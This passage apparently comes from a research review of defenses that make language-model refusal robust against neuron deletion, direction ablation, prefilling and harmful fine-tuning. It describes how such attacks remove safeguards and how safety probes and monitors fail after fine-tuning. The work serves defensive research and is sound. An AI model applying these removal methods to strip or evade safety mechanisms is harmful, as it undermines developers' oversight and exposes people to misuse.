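The common cause also raises the failure rate of a single pathway, from 0.3 to 0.37. Going from one pathway to three therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3, compared with 11 when the pathways are independent. With ten pathways, the failure rate is about six in a million if they are independent, but still about 0.1 if they share a common cause. After the first few pathways, a developer reduces risk much more by removing shared causes of failure than by adding pathways.

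How well these defenses withstand an attacker who searches for a common cause of failure depends on whether a low-effort intervention can disable them all at once. Experiments on these defenses should look for such an intervention.

### Fail-Closed Alignment

Coalson and Hong build their pathways one at a time, starting from an ordinary chat model. They begin each round by searching for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They use the optimization method of Wollschläger and colleagues and discard any candidate that merely combines directions from earlier rounds.

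Next they suppress every direction found so far. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ known directions, the model's activations $h$ become

$$\tilde{h} = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h,$$

which deletes everything in $h$ that lies along those directions. They apply this at every layer and token, but only while the model processes harmful requests.

The model then trains to refuse in that damaged state. The training objective is

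$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \tilde{h}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

The first term is low when the model, with the known directions suppressed, assigns a high probability to a refusal $y$ of harmful request $x$. The second term measures how far the model's answers to harmless requests, with nothing suppressed, have drifted from those of the original model $\theta_0$. The suppressed directions can't help lower the first term, so the model has to develop another way to refuse. The next round finds a direction in that new mechanism, suppresses it along with the earlier ones, and trains again.

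Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds, each with 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests. On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of the four strongest attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% over the first seven rounds and then leveled off. They removed the suppression at the end, so the finished model runs with no extra computation.

They compared their defense with four others on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six prompt attacks. Augmented refusal training adds examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. CAT trains the model against disturbances to its inputs, and latent adversarial training trains it against disturbances to its activations. DeepRefusal removes the original refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. The table gives each defense's average results over several models against prompt attacks and against the removal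 of one direction. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Defense | Attack success, prompts (%) | Attack success, one direction removed (%) | XSTest compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1 | 12.1 | 58.8 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 5.5 | 46.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 11.8 | 59.6 |
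| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 22.4 | 61.2 |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 1.6 | 2.5 | 79.6 |

The prompt results alone don't show that redundancy is responsible. Latent adversarial training isn't designed to build separate pathways, yet its average was only 0.44 percentage points higher, just short of a statistically significant difference (adjusted p = 0.051). The two defenses differ much more when an attacker can modify the activations. Removing the mean-difference direction from Llama 3 8B gave an attack success rate of 51.5% after latent adversarial training and 0% after Fail-Closed Alignment. So a model can resist jailbreak prompts very well and still depend on one direction.

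The best evidence about the layout comes from a comparison between two versions of Llama 3 8B. In the fail-closed version, each round of training suppressed all the directions found so far. In the single-direction version, each round suppressed only the newest direction, which left the model free to reuse the older ones. Both versions ended up with several directions that could cause refusal. In each, five of the ten directions pushed compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added individually. But when the researchers removed the directions cumulatively, attack success rose to 97% in the single-direction version and only from 0 to 1% in the fail-closed version. Several directions can therefore each cause refusal without being able to replace one another, and in this experiment only training against joint removal produced working backups.

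We don't know what the final backup is. The first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, but directions six to ten stayed near zero. If the model still refuses with all ten removed, something else must sustain the refusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

The 1% figure also somewhat overstates how well the defense works, because the model was trained to refuse without those same ten directions. In an appendix, the researchers searched the finished models for a new direction, as an attacker would. For Llama 3 8B, removing that one direction gave an attack success rate of 17%. That is far below the undefended model's 93%, but it is a better estimate than 1% of what someone starting from the released weights could achieve.

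The training also made refusal harder to remove by deleting neurons, although it had never targeted neurons. Coalson and Hong deleted safety neurons from four models, using the set-difference approach of Wei and colleagues, and tracked general accuracy. Three of the four undefended models reached at least 85% attack success with less than an 8% drop in accuracy. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success passed 85%.

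### Freezing or masking the safety neurons

SafeNeuron, by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), finds the neurons most closely related to safety and freezes them during preference optimization, a form of training that teaches a model to favor some answers over others. Since the frozen neurons can't change, the model has to store whatever it learns about refusing in other neurons.

SafeNeuron is easy to confuse with SN-Tune, a 2025 method. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* located safety neurons in less than 1% of a model's parameters, mostly in the attention layers, and introduced SN-Tune to train those neurons further. This reinforces the existing bottleneck, whereas SafeNeuron tries to make other neurons able to replace them. Xie and colleagues deleted neurons from Qwen 2.5 7B with and without SN-Tune, and attacks succeeded almost as often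 with it (273 of 313) as without it (279).

Freezing also has a weakness, because frozen neurons keep working during training and the model can go on relying on them. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead masks the safety neurons, setting their activations to zero while the model trains on harmful requests, so a refusal that depends on those neurons can't reduce the training loss. With about 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, this method cut the number of successful deletion attacks from 80–279 out of 313 to 1–44 across ten model configurations.

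### Distributed Safety Alignment

Xie and colleagues combine a mask with random damage. They score each neuron $i$ in the model's feed-forward layers by

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; -a_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}}{\partial a_i}\right)\right],$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ is low when the model is likely to refuse. The expression inside the brackets estimates how much the loss would rise if the neuron fell silent. Neurons that work against refusal get a score of zero.

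They mask the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training. They also apply *dropout*, which silences a new random 15% of the remaining activations each time. With masking alone, the model could move refusal into another small group of neurons, and an attacker would only have to find that group. The model trains on harmful and harmless requests with both the mask and dropout in place, and the finished model runs with every neuron active.

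Dropout favors a wide spread for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. Let $c_j$ be neuron $j$'s contribution to the model's total preference for refusing, and let $p$ be the dropout rate. The random silencing makes that preference fluctuate with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

If a single neuron contributes the full amount, say 1, the sum of the squared contributions is 1. If 100 neurons contribute 0.01 each, the total is the same, but the sum of squares is only 0.01. A larger sum of squares means larger fluctuations, which raise the average loss, so training pushes the model toward many small contributions. A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the preference an attacker can remove by deleting a given number of neurons.

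Xie and colleagues tested the result by locating the safety neurons again in each finished model and deleting about 3,700 of them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests then succeeded. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a standard way to train refusals.

| Model | Original | RLHF for safety | SafeNeuron | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
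| Qwen 2.5 14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemma 7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |

The defended models still worked after the deletions. Qwen 2.5 7B answered every harmless test request, and its score on ARC, a set of science questions, fell by only 1.4 points.

These results support redundancy less than the last column suggests. Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B with only the mask, with only dropout, and with neither, and between 21 and 38 attacks succeeded against those versions. So ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no artificial damage, accounts for most of the fall from 279, and the mask and dropout together account for the last 12 to 29 attacks. Much of the advantage over SafeNeuron may also come from the training data, since ordinary fine-tuning on that data did better than SafeNeuron on this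 model.

### NeuronGuard

Gao and colleagues address a different stage, when a developer adapts a model to a new task before release. They note that the neurons responsible for refusal change during training, so a list of them made at the start goes out of date.

Every 200 steps, NeuronGuard fits a simple classifier in each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and marks the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification. It then trains the model to refuse both with those neurons active and with them masked, using an additional loss term to keep the two sets of answers similar. As other neurons take over this role, later classifiers identify them and training masks them too.

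Safety training and the new task often pull the weights in opposing directions. When the two gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, $g_1$, and corrects it:

$$\hat{g}_1 = g_1 - \frac{\langle g_1, g_2\rangle}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2.$$

If $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, for example, the corrected gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$. It is at right angles to $g_2$, so a small step along it no longer undoes progress on the other objective. Choosing at random which gradient to correct keeps the correction from always falling on the same objective.

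On Llama 3.1 8B adapted to classify the sentiment of film reviews, an attack that deleted the safety neurons succeeded on 89% of harmful requests with no defense, 22% with SafeNeuron and 4% with NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard also reduced the success rates of five prompt attacks to 1% or less. It lowered accuracy on the film review task from 0.93 to 0.92, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B adapted to school mathematics from 0.65 to 0.58.

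Attack success under deletion rose from 4% to 29% when the list of neurons stayed fixed, and to 26% when it was updated only every 800 steps. Without the term that keeps the two sets of answers close, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, slightly more often than after refusal training with no masking (71%), so masking by itself evidently does not guarantee redundancy.

That 71% is hard to reconcile with the results on Distributed Safety Alignment, where plain refusal training removed most of the vulnerability. The studies used different models, data and ways of updating the weights, and the wording of the refusals may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues trained toward a fixed refusal template. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked repetitive refusal openings in a small model, OLMo 2 1B, to refusal features concentrated in few dimensions. Varied openings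 spread the changes over more dimensions and made refusal harder to remove by ablation. If this holds for larger models, developers could gain some robustness just by varying the first words of their training refusals.

### The assumptions behind NeuronGuard's bound

Gao and colleagues also offer a theorem that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success. Suppose a layer has $s$ safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each with probability $\alpha$, and masking covers a fraction $\rho$ of them. The chance of exploiting at least one neuron is

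$$1 - (1-\alpha)^{s} \quad\text{without the defense, and}\quad 1 - (1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s} \quad\text{with it.}$$

With $s = 20$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, these are about 0.88 and 0.65. The theorem also requires the masked and unmasked models to give similar enough answers. It assumes that a linear classifier can roughly separate harmful from harmless requests, that the attacker makes only limited changes to the safety neurons, and that small changes in activations cause only small changes in the output.

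Those conditions are fairly ordinary, but the argument's assumptions limit what it can show. It assumes that the attacker's chances with different neurons are independent, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that the attacker cannot reach masked neurons, although masking happens only during training and the released model uses all its neurons.

The third problem is that the formula counts an attack as successful if it exploits a single neuron, whereas an attacker would have to defeat every pathway in a redundant system. Under this formula, spreading refusal over more neurons would increase $s$ and make the model look less safe. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for NeuronGuard than the theorem is.

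### Harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so each of these methods needs a check for over-refusal. In Distributed Safety Alignment, when Xie and colleagues masked only 1,000 neurons in Qwen 2.5 7B, no attack succeeded after neuron deletion, but the model answered just 32.5% of harmless requests. When they masked 8,000 neurons, nine attacks succeeded and the model answered all the harmless requests. On XSTest, the 8,000-neuron version wrongly refused 4.8% of requests, compared with 4.0% for the original model.

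The effect of Fail-Closed Alignment on over-refusal varied by model. XSTest compliance fell from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B, but rose from 94% to 96% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Each figure comes from only 50 requests. The training data also included 200 XSTest requests, so over-refusal could be worse on other kinds of borderline requests. Average compliance with ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.5%.

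Still, the method compares well with DeepRefusal, its closest rival. On Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model, DeepRefusal had a lower average attack success rate, 0.7% compared with 1.9%. But it complied with only 38% of the XSTest requests, while the fail-closed model complied with all of them.

Gao and colleagues did not use an over-refusal benchmark. They report accuracy on sentiment, news, grammar and mathematics tasks, which contain few requests that a cautious model might mistake for dangerous ones. Over-refusal matters more in a redundant layout because a developer who later wants to correct a mistaken refusal has to change several mechanisms.

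### Attackers who know about the defense

An attacker may search for more neurons to delete after each round of deletions. When Xie and colleagues simulated this on Qwen 2.5 7B, successful attacks rose from 9 to 38 out of 313 after the second round and to 39 after the third, by which point they had deleted 10,191 neurons. In a separate test, they deleted neurons until refusal had weakened by a set amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the defended one. The second number is very close to the 8,000 neurons masked in training, so the model may tolerate roughly as much damage as it was exposed to in training. Tests with other mask sizes would show whether the match is a coincidence.

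Gao and colleagues tried two attacks designed with full knowledge of NeuronGuard. The first used five rounds of searching and deleting, and succeeded on 9% of requests, compared with 83% without a defense. The second used small neural networks to find neurons that linear classifiers miss, and succeeded on 5%.

The results are weaker when the attacker avoids the refusal mechanism instead of dismantling it. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. Coalson and Hong found that their method reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at or below 5.5% for the Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 14B, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3 8B, the model that kept refusing with ten directions removed. The refusals it was trained on all began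 at the first word, so perhaps none of its pathways learned to interrupt an answer already under way.

Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, they succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama 2 7B, compared with 98% for the original model.

### Common causes that remain

The clearest example of a common cause of failure comes from the tests of Distributed Safety Alignment. The defended Qwen 2.5 7B had withstood the deletion of thousands of neurons, but when Xie and colleagues removed a single refusal direction, attacks succeeded on 289 of 313 requests, almost as many as for the original model (299). On Llama 3.2 3B, however, the defense reduced successful attacks from 133 to 17.

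The Qwen result probably occurs because many neurons contribute to the same direction. Each neuron can fail without much effect, but removing the direction erases all their contributions at once. The model then has thousands of redundant neurons but a single bottleneck, the direction itself. Ying and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their own method, which they tested against deleting neurons but not against removing directions.

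Fail-Closed Alignment reported the opposite pattern, in which training against the loss of directions also protected the neurons. This comparison covers only a few small models, but it suggests that a developer who can train for only one kind of redundancy should choose directions. It also means that a defense needs tests at both levels before anyone says it has no single point of failure.

Even separate directions don't fail independently. Coalson and Hong measured how much jailbreaks weakened the five active directions in their defended Llama 3 8B. One attack weakened all five by 10 to 15%. Two others weakened the first two by 53 to 58% and the remaining three by 25 to 45%. Enough activity remained for the model to refuse, but every attack weakened every active direction, so calculations that assume independent pathways would overstate the protection.

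A shared dependence on recognizing harm, like the early danger signal in the toy network, would explain this. The attacks that still got through included requests disguised as fiction or training exercises, and Coalson and Hong report that the model failed to detect the harm in them. Wang and colleagues likewise found that safety behavior in their models relied on "stable and shared internal representations." None of these methods trains several separate harm detectors.

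Xie and colleagues state that their analysis does not guarantee fully independent routes. These methods produce routes that can fairly be called redundant, at least for the kinds of damage they train against, but the experiments don't show that the routes are independent.

### No test against harmful fine-tuning

The papers on Fail-Closed Alignment, Distributed Safety Alignment and NeuronGuard report no test against harmful fine-tuning, either in the main text or in the appendices. Gao and colleagues fine-tune their models, but on four harmless tasks and while the defense is running. An attacker would train on harmful examples after release, with the defense switched off. Ying and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who retrain the model.

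This gap is serious because fine-tuning is an obvious candidate for a common cause of failure. One fine-tuning run could weaken every pathway without anyone having to locate the components, and Qi and colleagues showed that it can take very few examples.

Redundancy might still help if weakening many mechanisms takes more training than weakening one. But the defenses themselves were trained only briefly. Xie and colleagues report 14.6 minutes for theirs, and an attacker could easily train for that long. Without an experiment, we have no good reason to expect that a model built to survive ablation will also survive long harmful fine-tuning.

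## The case for keeping safety in one known place

Spreading refusal over many components makes it harder for an attacker to remove, but also harder for the developer to maintain. Developers usually keep changing a model after its initial training. They adapt it to new tasks, let customers fine-tune it, and correct it when it refuses too much, and any of these changes can accidentally weaken refusal. If refusal has a known location, the developer can freeze that part during later training, monitor it with a *probe* (a small classifier that reads activations), test it after each update, and retrain it separately.

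The case is strongest for hosted models, because users can't delete or retrain any part of the model without the host's help. Coalson and Hong note that refusal can depend on as few as 0.2 to 3% of a model's neurons, which is dangerous in a released model but means a host has few neurons to protect.

### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in its original training, and that alignment only teaches it what kind of answer to give. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) applies this idea to safety. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse, plus a few stock refusals. The paper treats the choice to answer or refuse as a yes-or-no classification, which should need only a small part of the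 network.

To find that part, they scored each unit (a neuron or an input channel) by

$$I_j = \operatorname{Var}(x_j)\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert^2,$$

where $x_j$ is the unit's activation over a set of prompts and $\mathbf{w}_j$ contains the weights that carry it onward. The score is low if the activation hardly varies or the outgoing weights are small. They computed one score for safety, $I_S$, and another for general usefulness, $I_U$, and sorted the units into four kinds. Safety-critical units have the highest $I_S - I_U$, and utility-critical units have the lowest. Redundant units have the lowest $I_S + I_U$. Complex units are all the rest, and they serve both purposes. "Redundant" here means that a unit does little of anything, whereas a redundant behavior is one that has backups.

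Li and Kim then removed each kind from Llama 2 7B. The table shows attack success with no system prompt and average accuracy on six general tests. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases.

| Units removed | Share of all units | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 58.3% |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 84% | 56.9% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 48% | 42.7% |
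| Redundant | 14.8% | 19% | 55.5% |

Removing 1.4% of Llama 3 8B's units had a similar effect, raising attack success from 29% to 93%. But about 71% of the units in Llama 2 7B are complex units, which contribute to both safety and general ability.

### Freezing 7.5% of the units

Li and Kim also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers. More than half of the safety-critical units became complex units, and some complex units became utility-critical. The model seemed to learn the new task partly by reusing units that had supported safety.

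They therefore froze all the safety-critical units and the complex units most relevant to safety, which were another 6% of the model, for a total of roughly 7.5% of all units. They trained the rest on Dolly or on Alpaca, a similar dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an answer a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model and training data | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with frozen units |
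|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 2.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 2.4 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 5.8 | 33.9 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 5.8 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 45.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 |

Li and Kim describe the result as retaining safety, which is too strong. Freezing prevented about two fifths of the damage in Llama 2, less than a third in Mistral, and only 11 to 15% in Llama 3. It did better on AdvBench, a set of more direct harmful requests. Llama 2's rate there after Dolly training was 2.3% with frozen units and 10.6% without. Freezing didn't lower Llama 2's MMLU score, which was 47.9 after frozen training on Alpaca and 46.8 after ordinary training, but the frozen model needed twice as many passes through the data.

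The choice of which units to freeze made a difference. SPPFT, a 2025 method, freezes a block of middle layers that contains 28% of the parameters in Llama 2 7B. After Alpaca training, the model had an unsafe rate of 12.1% with this method, the same as when Li and Kim froze the 7.5% of parameters they had selected. When they extended their selection to 28%, the rate fell to 8.2%.

### Idle units as an alignment budget

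Alignment training often reduces a model's general ability, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. Li and Kim suggest avoiding it by putting new behavior into redundant units, which they estimate make up at least 20% of a pretrained model. They trained only that 20% of the original Llama 7B, which had no alignment training, on Alpaca. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 9.2 to 13.4, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 8.8. Its MMLU score rose only from 32.2 to 33.7, whereas full training raised it to 37.8.

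This experiment taught the model to follow instructions in general. Li and Kim expect the result to hold for safety training, which they treat as a special case, but they didn't test that. If safety training used idle units, an attacker could easily remove refusal from a released model by deleting those units, with little loss of ability.

### Retraining only the safety neurons

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, used a known location to strengthen refusal in hosted models. They trained a probe in each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and kept the neurons on which it relied unusually heavily. They grouped neurons with similar activity and trained one shared change for each group, so that neuron $i$ in group $c(i)$ has the weights

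$$\mathbf{w}'_i = \mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{u}_{c(i)}.$$

Only the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ change during training. Across ten text models, they had 0.4 million parameters on average, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning.

The average success rate of 1,000 jailbreak prompts fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, almost the same as with full fine-tuning (1.0%). LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights without looking for safety neurons, lowered it to 7.6%. With a different judge the improvement was smaller, from 17.0% to 3.9%, but full fine-tuning was again only slightly better, at 3.2%.

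The most useful result for a host comes from ten public variants of the same models, which other people had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance and Korean. Behrouzi and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded against these variants 53.8% of the time on average. Retraining the neurons already located in the original models reduced the rate to 0.8%, without a new search.

This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a list of safety neurons goes out of date during training, because the two methods use the list differently. Gao and colleagues needed to know where refusal was currently located so that they could mask it, whereas Behrouzi and colleagues needed neurons that could learn to refuse again. Behrouzi and colleagues' list was also fairly stable. Neurons found using two different harmful datasets overlapped by 90% on average, though other search methods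 have found much less consistent regions across ten datasets.

Some evidence suggests that the location itself helps. In models that process both images and text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found that training the identified safety neurons consistently worked better than training the same share of random neurons in the same layers.

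The retraining lowered average MMLU accuracy from 60.9% to 57.2% and accuracy on the ARC science questions from 74.0% to 69.1%. Behrouzi and colleagues report refusals on only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts. However, those prompts were reasoning questions from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so the result is weak evidence about harmless requests that look dangerous.

A host could also train the same neurons to make an overcautious model refuse less, using helpful answers to the requests it wrongly refuses. Turning refusal down for all requests would probably be too crude, because the model would also refuse fewer harmful ones. Knowing where refusal is located lets the host choose where to make the correction, but the host still needs training examples that separate harmful requests from wrongly refused ones.

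### Watching for damage

A developer can also monitor a few internal features during training and counteract changes in them. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behavior, such as giving wrong financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to look for features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the normal model and reduced it when weakened in the misaligned one. They also looked for features that caused misalignment when weakened in the normal model and reduced it when strengthened in the misaligned one.

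They then added a penalty to the training objective. For features that rise with misalignment, it is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. A mirror-image term covers features that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the bad direction, so the model can otherwise learn freely.

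In Llama 3.1 8B, this method cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. With much longer training, misalignment returned, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that it had moved to other features or layers. A fixed list of features to watch seems useful for a training run of ordinary length, but a host should repeat the search for features after longer runs.

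Probes have a more basic weakness, which is that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six safety-trained models, then applied them unchanged after fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful examples. The fine-tuned models refused at most 6% of harmful requests, yet the probability that a probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was still between 0.75 and 0.995. Before any alignment training, three of the underlying models separated the two kinds of prompt almost as well as their aligned versions did. The probes were detecting knowledge that the models had gained in their original training and that harmful fine-tuning had left largely intact.

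The attacks also shifted the probes' scores, so the old cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" often stopped working. In 49 of 72 measurements, accuracy at that cutoff was 60% or lower. Recalibrating with harmless prompts helped in some cases, but accuracy still ranged from 45% to 97%.

Monitoring the safety neurons directly may give a better warning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) followed a fixed set of them through 600 updates of harmful fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 43.7% of them became less active, while the models in the study complied with more harmful requests. But the paper concludes that a fixed set of neurons doesn't simply switch refusal on and off. A host that monitors internal signals should therefore still send the model harmful requests after every update and count how many it refuses.

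### Training around the frozen parts

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores could stop fine-tuning from eroding refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples with those weights frozen. The table shows attack success rates.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
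| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with 10 examples, especially when it covered more than half of the weights. With 50 or 100 examples, even freezing two thirds of the weights made little difference.

Li and Kim say their method succeeds where this one failed, but they tested it against much milder damage. In their experiment on the same model, ordinary Alpaca training raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.2% to only 5.3%. Wei and colleagues' training raised it to 94% with 100 Alpaca examples, on requests from the same benchmark and with a similar phrase-based judge. Differences in the training settings probably explain most of this gap. Li and Kim's results concern training on harmless data, so they don't show that freezing would stop someone who trains on harmful examples.

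Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, an idea known as the *alternative pathways hypothesis*. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tested it on Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had found that training on as few as 100 harmful examples in one language also weakened refusal in other languages, and they wanted to know which weights were responsible. They scored each weight by

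$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\big(\theta_i^{\text{attacked}} - \theta_i^{\text{original}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|,$$

which estimates how much that weight's change affected the model's responses to harmful requests. They selected the highest-scoring 20% for each language and identified the weights that the languages had in common.

Copying those weights from the attacked Qwen model into the original raised its rate of harmful answers in English from 0% to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% for the fully attacked model. Poppi and colleagues then froze these weights, repeated the attack, and located a new set. Copying the new set into the original model raised the rate to 30.5%.

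They also emphasize that the two sets had no weights in common, but the scoring method guarantees this, because a frozen weight doesn't change and so always scores zero. The evidence for alternative pathways is the 30.5%, which shows that changing either of two separate sets of weights is enough to weaken refusal substantially. Even if refusal depends on a small part of the network, training may be able to override it by changing weights in many other places.

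Lee and colleagues traced this rerouting through the layers. They ran an attacked model and its original on the same text, replacing one layer's activations in the attacked model with the original's at every step. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this restored refusal from about layer 15 onward. They then froze the first 18 layers and repeated the attack on the rest. The model again refused almost nothing, and replacing activations now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28 onward.

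The same approach failed on all six models. After training on 100 harmful examples with the selected layers frozen, none refused more than 3% of harmful requests, compared with at least 91% before the attack. Lee and colleagues also froze the layers recommended for SPPFT in four other models. Those models refused at most 19% of requests, and freezing the recommended layers protected them no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Across the six main models, freezing did raise the share of answers that contained no standard refusal but that a safety classifier rated safe, from 7% to 30%.

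Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B refused nearly as often as before, and two other models kept part of their refusal. Llama's protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. When 5% of a 100-example training set was harmful, Llama still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and learned the intended task. At 15%, it refused only 8 to 14%. A host can therefore use freezing to protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but a customer who wants to remove refusal can include more harmful examples.

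### Who can enforce a freeze

A freeze is a rule about which weights a training program may update. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the host runs that program and can apply the rule whether or not the customer agrees. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs their own program and can leave the rule out. A published list of safety units would also help an attacker decide what to delete, and keeping the list secret would give little protection, because anyone with the weights can repeat the search.

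The host also has the weights from before and after each fine-tuning run, so it can compare them and try to repair the damage. Lee and colleagues split the change in the weights into simple components and removed the two largest. After short fine-tuning runs on four models, the repaired models refused between 76 and 100% of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three passes through the training data but only 35% after eight, and it failed completely against an attack designed to spread the change over more components.

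*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a softer constraint on training called AsFT, which compares an aligned model's weights with an unaligned model's and penalizes updates at right angles to the difference. The host has to enforce this constraint as well. Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment directions also serve general learning, which is a reason to test such a constraint carefully before relying on it.

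The main benefits of keeping safety in a known location mostly hold for a hosted model. The host can monitor a small set of components, audit them after each update, retrain them with little compute, and reduce accidental damage from customers' data. It still has to screen that data for deliberate attacks and defend the same small mechanism against jailbreaks. Behrouzi and colleagues limit their claims to hosted models and acknowledge that someone with full access can alter the finished model directly, however its developer trained it to refuse.

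The developer of an open-weight model can use all of these tools before release, and people who adapt the model in good faith can keep using them afterward. But the tools offer no protection against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, and a clean bottleneck makes removal easier. A developer who plans to release the weights therefore needs a safeguard that resists training even when the person training the model doesn't want to keep it.

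## The case for making safety costly to train away

Someone who downloads a model to train out its refusals needs the result to be both harmful and capable. A model that agrees to every request but can no longer write a coherent paragraph can't help build a weapon. A defense can therefore work either by keeping the model from becoming harmful or by making it lose its abilities during that training. On this view, the number of pathways to refusal, which redundancy training tries to increase, matters less than how much effort or lost capability it takes to remove them.

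The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Henderson and colleagues with arguing early on that when outsiders can change a model's weights, the developer needs something in the weights themselves that makes harmful adaptation take more resources. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Representation Noising*. A defense succeeds if pushing harmfulness past a chosen threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run. The model must also keep its ordinary abilities and resist harmful examples that the developer never saw. Finally, it must remain trainable for harmless purposes, because an open-weight model that nobody can adapt would lose much of the benefit of being open.

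### Anchoring and self-destruction

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning into two strategies, using two quantities. *Harmful loss* measures how badly a model predicts harmful answers to harmful requests, so it falls as the model learns to comply. *Capability loss* measures how badly the model does on general tasks.

Twelve of the fifteen defenses mainly use *anchoring*, which is meant to keep harmful loss high however the attacker trains. The other three use *self-destruction*, which lets harmful loss fall but makes capability loss rise with it, so the attacker ends up with a compliant model that can't do much. Some methods combine the two.

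### Rehearsing the attack

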